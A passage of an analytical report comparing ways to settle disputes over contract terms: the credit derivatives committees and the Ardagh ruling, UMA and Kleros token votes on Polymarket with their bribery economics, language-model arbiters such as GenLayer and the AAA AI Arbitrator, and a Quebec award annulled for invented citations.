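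Agents will probably reproduce this gap between regular and occasional users. A company whose agents sign thousands of licences a month will learn how each arbiter rules, but a clinic that signs two a year won't. ADRP would index every ruling by arbitrator and verdict, giving both sides the same record, but its first version lacks the tools to search it. Win rates alone can also mislead, because an arbiter may often rule for buyers only because the buyers in its cases were right.

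### A committee that reads terms for a whole market

The closest commercial precedent for a shared arbiter of meaning is the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees. A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a company's or government's debt. The seller pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event" under a set of standard definitions, such as bankruptcy or certain kinds of restructuring.

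Until 2009, the two sides of each contract had to work out for themselves whether there had been a credit event. Many firms had bought protection from one counterparty and sold it to another, so a firm might have to pay on one contract while its counterparty on the other denied that a credit event had occurred. The committees ended this by issuing a single ruling on each question, which binds the parties to every contract on standard terms.

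*Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), describes five committees, each for a different part of the world. The rules allow each committee up to ten dealers, chosen mainly by trading volume, and five other firms, which must be large investors or heavy users of credit derivatives. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee payment, attend but don't vote. The seats are hard to fill, partly because members fear lawsuits and regulatory investigations. The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has eleven voting members (eight banks and three investment firms).

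Major decisions need 80 percent of the votes, so three dissenters out of eleven can block one. The question then goes to three independent external reviewers, who read written arguments, hold a hearing and give a binding answer. By April 2024 this had happened four times. The committees are fast by legal standards: of 142 questions over five years, they answered about 20 percent within a week and 57 percent within 30 days.

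The committees' weakness is that a member bank voting on whether a credit event has occurred may gain or lose from the answer. Critics say that members could "vote their book", meaning vote for the answer that favors their own positions. Since 2016 each member has had to keep written policies on conflicts of interest, but the minimum standard lets the person who votes know how much money the firm has at stake. At the time of Linklaters' review, a member could step aside because of a conflict only if it or an affiliate was the borrower in question, and the committees' secretary did not check whether members followed their policies.

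Linklaters considered the members' conflicts of interest the greatest risk in the system, although it found a broad consensus that the committees' answers are usually right. Many of the people it consulted were committee members. Most votes are unanimous, and members have a reason not to distort a definition, because a bank that gains from the distortion today may lose from it next year. Linklaters recommended adding independent voters, such as retired judges, and letting the committees refer hard questions to an independent panel. Adding more investment firms would not solve the problem, because they have positions too.

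### The Ardagh ruling

In 2025, the system handled a dispute over the meaning of "bind". Ardagh, an Irish packaging company, agreed with most of its noteholders to restructure its debt, and completed the deal on 12 November. Under the standard definitions, a restructuring can count as a credit event once the company has agreed it with enough noteholders "to bind all holders". Enough had agreed by the end of September, but the deal still had conditions to meet, so the two sides disagreed about whether it already bound everyone. Both accepted a statement of agreed facts, which left mainly the meaning of the words in dispute.

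The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) lists how each firm voted on whether a credit event had occurred. For two dates in October, seven members voted that none had yet occurred and four voted that one had. For two later dates, JPMorgan Chase switched sides, which narrowed the majority to six to five. All eleven agreed that one had occurred by 12 November. The decision doesn't disclose the firms' trading positions, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them voted to benefit its own trades.

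When members of a Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee disagreed about dates and neither side had 80 percent of the vote, three London barristers reviewed the question. The committee selects the reviewers, and its records show that it approved one of the three as a new member of the pool at the same meeting. The reviewers had to choose between two answers, as an arbiter does with a yes-or-no question.

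The External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025) was a unanimous "yes" for all four dates, against the committee's majority. The panel rejected the "yes" side's initial argument that an agreement counts as soon as its supporters have the power to bind everyone, and held that the noteholders must actually be bound. It found that they were, because a party to a contract is bound even if conditions must still be met before anyone carries it out, and the terms of the notes committed the minority to the majority's decision.

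The "no" side's barrister proposed ignoring minor conditions and waiting for important ones. The panel objected that the definitions don't make this distinction and that a committee often can't find out which conditions remain. It also pointed out that the proposed test had gone through six formulations.

Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) estimates that the ruling affects more than $3.5 billion of protection in 1,100 contracts, and notes that the referral was the first in almost a decade. Jones Day represented the "yes" side. Linklaters, which had reviewed the committees a year earlier, is named on the "no" side's brief (Weiniger, Firth and colleagues, *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position*). It is hard to find specialists in a narrow field who don't have such ties.

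The panel's independence had a drawback here. The two sides disagreed about whether an early or a late trigger suits the market better, and the panel said it could not form an informed view without data or expert evidence. Bankers on the committee would have had an informed view, but they had money at stake. The panel also saw earlier committee decisions, but the published information was too limited to help.

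### Reforms since 2024

Several reforms address these weaknesses. A Governance Committee, set up in 2025, now controls the rules, while the older committees still apply the definitions. Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee* describes the new committee as separate from the older ones and uninvolved in their rulings. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence would become the independent administrator.

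The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a March draft, would require the committees to take up certain questions about widely traded borrowers automatically. The committees would also have to publish the main reasons for each ruling, but they could publish dissenting views only if the voting members unanimously agreed. This is a poor compromise, because the losing side's reasons are often the best guide to the next dispute. In July the Governance Committee told the committees to draft rules for receiving information that is not yet public (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026).

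Reform of the committees' membership has moved more slowly. The voting members announced in April 2026 were still banks and investment firms (DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome*).

### When the candidates are models

Unlike a retired judge, a model can be tested on a thousand imaginary disputes in an afternoon before it is appointed. If both sides run the same tests, the ignorant party in the example with five models learns what the other side knows, and striking again selects model C. The tests need enough cases to tell the candidates apart. With 100 cases, a model that rules for buyers half the time overall will usually do so in 40 to 60 percent of the tests, which is too wide a range to rank candidates that are ten points apart. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 47 to 53 percent. A company with a large archive of old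 disputes will still have better test cases than a newcomer.

Testing also makes it easier to rig the choice. Suppose the research firm already plans to sell synthetic records when it negotiates the licence. It can test that case on a hundred models and propose one that classifies the sales as research. The hospital could run the same test, but only if it thinks of synthetic records. Choosing early is useful because neither side knows which reading it will want, but in this case the firm already knows. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing on a list of arbiters and drawing one at random after signing.

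Three members of Kleros make a similar argument in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They found that two models ruled for the consumer at different rates on the same 99 disputes, and they expect companies to write the model that favours them more into their terms. A customer who can only accept or refuse those terms has no chance to reject a proposed arbitrator.

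A model's maker collects the fee for its work as an arbiter. If large customers decide which models go into thousands of contracts, the maker has the same incentive to please them that FINRA's arbitrators have to please brokers. Paying the maker a flat fee that does not depend on the number of appointments would weaken that incentive, and Egan and colleagues suggest the same for human arbitrators.

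The company that makes the arbiter model could be a party to the dispute, own part of a party, or supply the model behind one side's agent. Excluding every maker with such a tie would be cleanest, but it could leave no arbiter to choose, because few companies make the strongest models and most large businesses buy from at least one of them. A company that supplies both agents has at least roughly balanced commercial interests. The parties could also choose a model with public weights, run by an independent host. Its maker would never see the case, but could have trained a bias into the model before release.

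One model may also end up deciding the same term in a great many agreements. As with the Determinations Committees, the advantage is that a word means the same thing in every contract. But a committee announces one answer that everyone can plan around, whereas a model rules on each dispute separately and may answer differently when the question is worded differently. The organisation that keeps the list of approved models could publish rulings on common terms and have later cases follow them. It would also need something like external review, because a mistaken reading of "research" would affect every licence that names the model.

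### Lists, disclosure and challenges

The three Kleros members propose adapting tools from arbitration, including approved lists, disclosure and a right to challenge. An approved list saves small parties the cost of testing models and keeps out incompetent ones, but it also gives power to whoever maintains it. In ADRP that is SwarmSync, whose business depends on companies adopting the protocol, so it will most want to please the companies that could bring the most deals. It would be safer for a body with equal numbers of regular buyers and sellers to maintain the list, provided someone also represents occasional users.

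Disclosure should cover the exact version of the model, the instructions it receives with the case, its maker's dealings with either side, and its results on a public set of test cases. ADRP requires each AI panel to have a credential that states where its models come from and includes a model card, a maker's summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. The credential does not have to disclose business ties to the parties. Disclosure does little to help people who can't interpret it, as brokerage customers show, but a small party's own agent could probably read the test results and advise which models to strike.

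The right to challenge the arbiter is the hardest part to design, and ADRP has no procedure for objecting to an arbitrator. Every model is slightly biased, so if bias alone were grounds for a challenge, the side that expected to lose could always object. In the hospital's licence, the right to object to how the model tends to rule should therefore expire at signing, because both sides can test the model before then. The right to object to a hidden business tie should last until a few days after the tie is discovered. Someone other than the model has to decide that objection, and the money should stay in escrow until they do.

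## Oracles that settle disputes by deposits and votes

Parties can also let anyone answer the question instead of appointing an arbiter. Someone states an answer and backs it with a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else puts down a deposit against it. If people keep disagreeing, holders of a digital token vote. UMA, short for Universal Market Access, runs an oracle of this kind. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses, so every shareholder's payout depends on how UMA interprets the question.

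### From a claim to a vote

UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer as true unless someone objects in time. As of late November 2026, the documentation of Polymarket gives these steps for a typical market:

1. A proposer names the winning answer and deposits a bond, typically $750. This is a bonded claim.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the claim by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
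3. A challenge opens a second round with a new proposal. Polymarket added this round so that an obviously wrong challenge would not hold up payment (Polymarket's *uma-ctf-adapter*).
4. If someone challenges the second proposal too, UMA's token holders decide. They debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about 48 hours.

A market that goes to a vote takes four to six days in all. Each staked token carries one vote. Voters submit sealed choices and reveal them later, so nobody can copy another's vote. UMA then takes part of each minority voter's stake and gives it to the majority. It set this penalty at 0.1 percent of the stake when it launched the current voting system in 2023.

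The public debate is a drawback for private contracts. The hospital could hardly post its licence and the firm's logs in an open chat channel.

### When a challenge pays

In the May 2026 version of Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a dispute gets its own bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger who deposits $750 therefore gains $375 or loses $750. If p is the challenger's chance of winning, a challenge pays on average when

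p × $375 > (1 − p) × $750, which means p > 2/3.

The size of the bond cancels out, because doubling it doubles both the gain and the loss. Someone with no other interest in the question should challenge whenever the chance of winning is better than two in three.

For someone with money on the answer, the sum is different. If V is what the challenger gains from a different answer, a challenge pays when

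p × ($375 + V) > (1 − p) × $750, which means p > 750 / (1,125 + V).

Suppose the hospital and the firm used this oracle, and a proposer claimed that selling synthetic records is research. With V at $100,000, the hospital should challenge if its chance of winning is above 0.74 percent. If it had to make both challenges itself, the threshold would still be only 1.5 percent. The firm would challenge the opposite claim just as readily. The deposit would deter only challenges with almost no chance of winning, so almost every real disagreement about "research" would end in a vote.

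A larger bond would deter more weak challenges. It would have to exceed about $11,800 to deter a challenger with a one in ten chance of winning and $100,000 at stake. A bond that size would also deter a small clinic with a decent case but little cash.

Proposers face much worse odds. If the reward is $5 and every wrong answer draws a challenge, a proposer needs to be more than 99.3 percent sure to expect a profit. Nobody can be that sure about a disputed word, so the people most willing to propose an answer to an ambiguous question are likely to be those who have bet on the outcome.

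### Why voters are expected to tell the truth

The payment rule rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Let q be a voter's estimate of the chance that the majority will say "yes", R the reward for being in the majority and S the penalty for being in the minority. On average, the voter expects to earn qR − (1 − q)S by voting "yes" and (1 − q)R − qS by voting "no". Voting "yes" therefore pays more whenever q is above one half, whatever the voter believes the true answer to be.

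Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to do what the others do. Everyone voting "yes" is stable, and so is everyone voting "no". The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people in such games look for an answer that stands out, now called a focal point or Schelling point. He asked people where in New York they would try to meet someone they could not communicate with, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station.

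Designers of voting oracles expect the truth to be the focal point. If the question is who won a football match, every voter can look up the score and knows that the others can too, while voters who wanted to lie would first have to agree on the same false answer.

This reasoning is weakest when a term has two natural readings, because then two answers stand out. A voter may be certain that selling synthetic records is not research and still have to guess what the other voters think. Voters will therefore look for any signal they can all see. According to PolymarketGuide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* (2025), an independent guide, UMA's approach relied heavily on precedent, the spirit of the question and the market price. Precedent is a sensible guide, but relying on the price is circular, because traders set it partly by guessing how the vote will go.

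*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a report for the financial magazine *Barron's*, describes voters following two such signals in turn. Polymarket had asked whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, and about $12 million of contracts depended on the answer. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a call that month. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced a "yes" vote on Discord, and the odds of "yes" climbed to 96.5 percent without any new reports of a call. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no".

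### Drawn juries on Kleros

Kleros also pays people for agreeing with the majority, but it gives each dispute to a small jury. People stake its token, PNK, in a court for a particular subject, and software draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes. The first jury, which often has three members, reads the evidence and the court's written policy before voting. The losing side can pay for an appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so juries grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. The final ruling determines which jurors in every round gain or lose tokens.

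Drawing jurors at random makes it harder for a large holder to control a case. Someone with 20 percent of the stakes in a court has about a 10 percent chance of holding a majority on a jury of three, and a 0.4 percent chance on a jury of 15. In a UMA vote, a holder with 20 percent of the participating tokens always has 20 percent of the voting weight. Appeals also give the first jurors a reason to be careful, because they have to predict what a larger jury would decide.

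For a word like "research", a larger jury mainly measures more accurately which reading token holders prefer. Kleros is still better suited to such a dispute than UMA, because a court's policy can set out how jurors should interpret a term, and a specialised court may attract people who know the subject.

### Buying the vote

An attacker can corrupt a token vote by buying tokens. This is profitable if the wrong ruling is worth more than the attack costs. The cost is the price of the tokens plus any penalty, minus what the attacker can resell the tokens for. Devor gives a price of $0.51 per UMA token in May 2026 and a total market value of roughly $46 million. Half of all the tokens would have cost about $23 million at that price, although buying so many would have driven the price up.

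The real figure is lower, because only tokens used to vote affect the result. If holders vote with 20 million tokens, just over 10 million are enough to decide it, and those are worth about $5.1 million. The attacker also gets much of the money back unless the attack destroys the token's price.

The price of a majority has to be compared with the total an attacker could win across all open disputes, since a majority bought for one dispute can decide the others too. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026. An attacker would not spend $5 million to win a single $100,000 licence, but might to win thousands of licences that used the same oracle. To prevent this, a cap would have to apply to the total in dispute rather than to each contract.

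Someone who already owns many tokens doesn't have to buy a majority to sway a vote. In March 2025, a holder cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the total cast, for "yes" on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. The market paid out on "yes" although the two countries had not signed a deal. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification but gave no refunds.

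### The p + epsilon bribe

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, described a cheaper attack in 2015. Suppose 1,000 voters each get $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes for a false answer, payable only if that answer loses. A smart contract holds the money, so voters don't have to trust the attacker to pay.

| A voter's payment | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
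|---|---|---|
| For voting for the true answer | $10 | $0 |
| For voting for the false answer, no bribe | $0 | $10 |
| For voting for the false answer, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a vote for the false answer pays more in both columns. If every voter chooses the higher payment, the false answer wins, and the attacker owes nothing and gets back the full $11,000 deposit needed to make the promise credible. The attack's name comes from the normal payment, p, and the small extra, epsilon, which is $1 here.

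One argument that voters will refuse bribes is that they own the token, and its price will fall if the oracle becomes known for false rulings. A holder with 5 percent of the tokens would lose far more from that fall than the bribe is worth. But a small holder has little reason to refuse, because one small vote hardly affects the result.

Voters could also organise against the attacker. If 600 of them agree to vote for the true answer while 400 take the bribe, the true answer wins and the attacker has to pay out $4,400. But each of the 600 could earn another dollar by breaking the agreement, so they need a way to enforce it.

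Appeals also make bribery more expensive, because the attacker has to offer the bribe again to each larger jury. Augur, an older prediction market, has a more drastic defence. Its token holders can split into rival versions of the system and leave the dishonest majority with tokens that nobody wants.

All these replies assume that voters know which answer is false. In a dispute over what a term means, half of them may already prefer the attacker's reading, so the attacker needs to bribe only a few more. Nobody could easily show afterwards that the bribe changed the result.

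### Polymarket's disputes over words

The dispute over whether Trump and Xi had talked was mainly factual, because a complete record of Trump's calls would have settled it. The vote established only that voters did not consider the published evidence good enough. Voters can reach that conclusion even if the call took place and one of the participants says so.

Most of Polymarket's best-known disputes are about what words mean. In 2025 it asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. UMA's voters decided on "no" in July, reasoning that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought either answer could be defended. Everyone had seen the same photographs, so more evidence could not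 have helped. The market's rules did not define "suit", so the voters chose a definition after people had placed their bets. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts the size of the suit market at $237 million.

The dispute over peace with Iran concerned the word "permanent". Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a permanent end to hostilities. The market was still in dispute on 15 June. Nobody can know on the day of an agreement whether peace will last, so an arbiter can only judge what the two governments have promised, and an interim agreement does not obviously promise permanence. Parties who use a word like "permanent" should say whether it refers to the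 promise or to what happens afterwards.

In the third case, the facts were precise. Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Traders who had bet "yes" pointed to the dates of the sale. According to The Defiant, Polymarket told voters that no sale had been confirmed within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify.

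UMA's voters upheld "no" with 98.6 percent of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. One trader complained that because Polymarket had changed the rules, the voters had to ratify the result, however ridiculous they thought it. Polymarket's policy is that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. The question asked about a sale, not an announcement, so the "yes" side had the better argument based on the question alone. Requiring confirmation by the deadline is reasonable because it lets a market close on time, but traders needed to know about that rule before they bet.

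The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that Polymarket's reading was right, because voters who expected the others to follow the note had a financial reason to follow it too. PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA* calls clarifications the main way Polymarket shapes outcomes, and says that voters usually treat them as authoritative. Polymarket is therefore often the arbiter of disputed words in practice. The equivalent in the hospital's licence would be a clause that let the escrow's operator explain what "research" means after the dispute had begun.

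Two smaller cases follow the same pattern. Devor mentions a vote on whether Israel had "invaded" Lebanon. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's American platform would go "live" before the end of the year. Polymarket wrote the question and controlled the launch, but when it opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that counted as "live".

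### Who votes

In May 2026, journalists at three publications used public blockchain records to study UMA's voters. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) wrote *The Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that they found at least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one in five disputes at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

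A Bloomberg analysis quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* found similar concentration, with nine wallets accounting for roughly half of all the UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket disputes. Because one person can own several wallets, even fewer people may have cast those votes.

Devor found more conflicts of interest than the *Journal* did. In a random sample of 50 disputed markets from a recent four-month period, 36 (72 percent) had voters with active bets on the question, and in all 36 those voters voted the way they had bet. The *Journal*'s figure was one in five, and chance can't explain so large a gap. The two analyses probably differ in the period they cover and in how they match wallets to accounts, so the true rate remains uncertain.

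That last finding looks worse than it is, because someone who honestly believes that an outfit is a suit will bet on "yes" and vote "yes", as will someone who only wants the money, and the records don't show who is who. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that these votes had not changed any outcome. That is a fair point about the vote counts, but a voter can also influence others by announcing a position on Discord, as the holder with 10 percent of the vote did in the market on Trump and Xi.

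Polymarket's defence is that voters lose part of their stake for an incorrect vote, but the penalty is far too small to offset a large bet. At 0.1 percent, a voter with $500,000 in tokens loses $500. The Defiant describes a trader in the Strategy market who had bet $19,610 and stood to collect about $200,000. The penalty also applies only to voters in the minority, so a conflicted voter who helps a wrong answer win loses nothing and earns a reward.

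A voter known as Scout, whom a group of UMA voters removed over allegations of manipulation, admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he had money. According to Chepkova, he defended the practice to the *Journal* by arguing that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest is voters who don't know enough. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees face the same choice, but they have named voters and outside review. UMA's voters are anonymous, so a rule excluding anyone with a bet would be hard to enforce, because a voter could place the bet from another wallet.

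### The 0.2 percent and the whitelist

Polymarket also told Devor that only 0.21 percent of its markets, about one in 476, had triggered a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. This supports the claim that deposits settle routine questions cheaply. But many of Polymarket's markets are on sports scores and prices, which leave little to dispute. The figure also counts every market equally, whether it is worth $200 or $200 million. Two agents with a disputed term would need to know how often the vote reaches a defensible reading of an ambiguous case, which the figure does not measure. Researchers who score language models by their agreement with UMA's votes do not measure it either, because the votes may be wrong.

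A reform in 2025 reduced the number of disputes. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that UMA's token holders approved a new contract on 6 August under which only approved addresses could propose answers. The first list had 37 addresses, which belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 percent accuracy. Anyone could still challenge an answer. Critics objected that the change concentrated control and that clearer market rules would help more.

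UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) compares August with the first month of enforcement, from 5 September to 8 October. Incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent. UMA then lowered the entry requirement to five proposals with at least 95 percent accuracy, and by November the list had 177 addresses. Comparing two months can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of questions. But the drop is large, and enforcement is a plausible cause because inexperienced proposers had often submitted answers too early.

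The whitelist did not stop the growth in votes. Devor counted 354 votes in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier, and Chepkova reports that by mid-May more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration, already above the total for 2025. Polymarket had grown too, so the rate per market may still have fallen. Better proposers can prevent careless claims, but not a disagreement over the meaning of "permanent" when both sides have read the rules and have money on the answer.

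### What Polymarket uses in December 2026

Polymarket's international platform still uses UMA for ordinary prediction markets. For markets on whether a price will go up or down in a set period, it uses average prices from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. A program compares the starting and ending prices, so nobody has to vote. On the separate American platform, Polymarket's own staff check whether a market has met its criteria (PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*). Its competitor Kalshi also decides its own disputes.

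Polymarket has also built a new set of contracts, Protocol V2, which it now lists as deployed alongside the older ones. In V2, a program called OracleAggregator collects results from approved sources and passes the final one to the market. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review from July, examines the component that connects V2 to UMA. V2 keeps the bonds, challenges, second round and token vote, but trusted operators control more of the steps around them. UMA's staff open each request and choose its bond and challenge period. Even after a vote, an approved "resolver" has to finalise the result before the market can use it.

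V2 also stores Polymarket's clarifications in a permanent history attached to each question, which at least lets an outsider check when an interpretation changed. In the contracts that OpenZeppelin describes, an administrator or arbitrator on Polymarket's side can set a market's result directly if UMA's process gets stuck. But The Defiant's June coverage of the Strategy dispute reported that Polymarket could not override the vote.

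The override could correct an absurd ruling, but it could also let an operator with a stake in the outcome replace a sound one. Agents that name such an oracle in an appointing clause should therefore specify the version of the contracts and say who may override a vote and on what grounds. They should also set their own deadline, because OpenZeppelin found that nothing in the program limits how long a question can stay unresolved. Without a deadline, the hospital's $100,000 could remain in escrow until one of the operators acted.

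## Language models as arbiters, alone and in panels

A language model has no tokens at stake and no bet on the answer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in UMA's votes. It is also cheap. Kota puts the cost of OOTruthBot, UMA's own model-based oracle, at about half a cent per question. The quality of a model's rulings is harder to establish, particularly when the dispute is about what a word means.

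### What the model receives and returns

A model's only information about a dispute is what the software sends it and, if it is allowed to search the web, what it finds there. Under the clause for the hospital's licence, it would receive the yes-or-no question, the rule for interpreting "research" and the evidence the clause allows.

Kota's experiment gave each model a simpler file, containing a question from the prediction market Kalshi, the market's rules, its closing date and up to ten web sources. The model had to return "yes" or "no", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its reasoning.

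The models had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, and this caused some of their mistakes. For example, one question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. The ten sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered "no" because none of the sources reported the index above that level, but it had passed it. OOTruthBot can answer "Too Early" when there is too little evidence, and Kota recommends a similar third option.

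An arbiter of meaning needs a different third option, which is to answer that the agreement supports both readings. A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" will pick one even when the agreement is ambiguous, and the parties can't tell whether the case was clear. The appointing clause can provide for a person to decide ambiguous cases.

### GenLayer's panel of models

GenLayer, the blockchain company introduced earlier, puts each question to several models. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* gives these steps:

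1. Software picks five validators at random. A validator is a computer on the network that runs an AI model, and different validators may run different models.
2. One validator, the leader, gets an answer from its model and publishes it.
3. The other four put the same question to their own models and compare the results with the leader's.
4. If a majority accepts the leader's answer, it stands. Otherwise a new leader tries.
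5. For a short period, anyone can post a bond and appeal. Extra validators then vote on whether to overturn the answer. If they do, the panel doubles in size, a new leader proposes an answer and everyone votes again. Appeals can continue until the panel includes every validator.

Two models seldom produce identical text, so the contract's developer writes a rule for when two answers count as equivalent. For an insurance claim, a validator might accept the leader's answer if its own answer also confirms a hurricane of roughly the same category and location. GenLayer's *FAQ* lists three ways to compare answers: an exact match, a model's judgment against written criteria, or the developer's own code.

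In a sample contract from GenLayer, a model plays a wizard who guards a gold coin and decides whether to give it to an adventurer. The validators compare only the yes-or-no field. If the hospital's contract worked like this, five models could agree on "no" for five different reasons, and the ruling would record only the leader's.

The equivalence rule can also change who wins. Suppose each validator has an independent 60 percent chance of drawing a model that counts the sale of synthetic records as research. If validators compare their yes-or-no answers with the leader's, "yes" wins about 70 percent of the time. If they must accept any reasonable answer, both readings pass, and "yes" wins whenever the leader answers "yes", which is 60 percent of the time. Under either rule, the same dispute would get the opposite ruling three or four times out of ten. Developers can also switch the comparison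 off and trust the leader alone, which is cheaper.

GenLayer says that its network settles questions in under an hour, usually for less than a dollar, and that a UMA dispute can take 98 hours and cost between $4,000 and $100,000. It publishes no record of decided cases alongside these figures. The company presents the network as a first instance that complements the courts.

It also argues that a false answer is unlikely to win a majority because the validators run different models. The argument holds only if those models make different mistakes.

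### A model that drafts and a person who decides

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) keeps a person in charge of its AI Arbitrator. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the service that November for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the AAA trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

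The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a tool that both parties must agree to use. They submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources, and a language model summarises them. The parties can correct these summaries before the model analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews, revises and issues the award. The parties never see the model's analysis or draft.

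Because of that secrecy, nobody outside the AAA can tell how much the human arbitrator contributes. Someone who starts from a finished draft may be inclined to accept it, especially in a service meant to save time. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the model's decision in their case. The AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the result without revealing anything about individual disputes.

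So far there is little to publish. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by another law firm, reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less. Quinn Emanuel's article already gives those figures, before any award had been issued, so they probably come from tests. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which is roughly twice the advertised saving in time.

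The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" when asked whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases. The hospital's dispute has simple facts and needs no witnesses, but the tool probably wouldn't suit it because the meaning of "research" is a matter of judgment.

### The award with invented sources

A Canadian case shows what can happen if a human arbitrator signs without checking. Osman, a company that runs a care home in Montreal, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but no residents. Its agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but Osman gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. In his own legal reasoning, he cited one article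 and four decisions that did not exist.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award on 22 April and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Nobody had direct proof that AI wrote the award, but the judge, Martin Sheehan, inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

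The court annulled the award because the parties had chosen a particular person, from a list of ten names, and were entitled to have him do the reasoning. A wrong conclusion would not have been grounds for annulment, because judges in Quebec may not correct an arbitrator's legal errors in such a case. Sheehan noted that the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, and added that a proper check of the sources might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

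The ruling doesn't ban AI. Arbitrators may use research assistants and similar help, and Sheehan left open the possibility that an award could stand if AI played a minor part or the false citations concerned a less important point. Part of his account of the risks fits older software better than language models. He describes programs that follow fixed logic to a predetermined result, but a language model can give different answers to the same question.

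According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the case appears to be the first in which a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. The ground for annulment closely resembles one in the New York Convention and one in the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template for national arbitration statutes, so courts elsewhere may follow the ruling.

David Horton, the law professor cited earlier, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in an American court, because judges there generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. An earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, could have tested this. The claimant alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but in December 2025 a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

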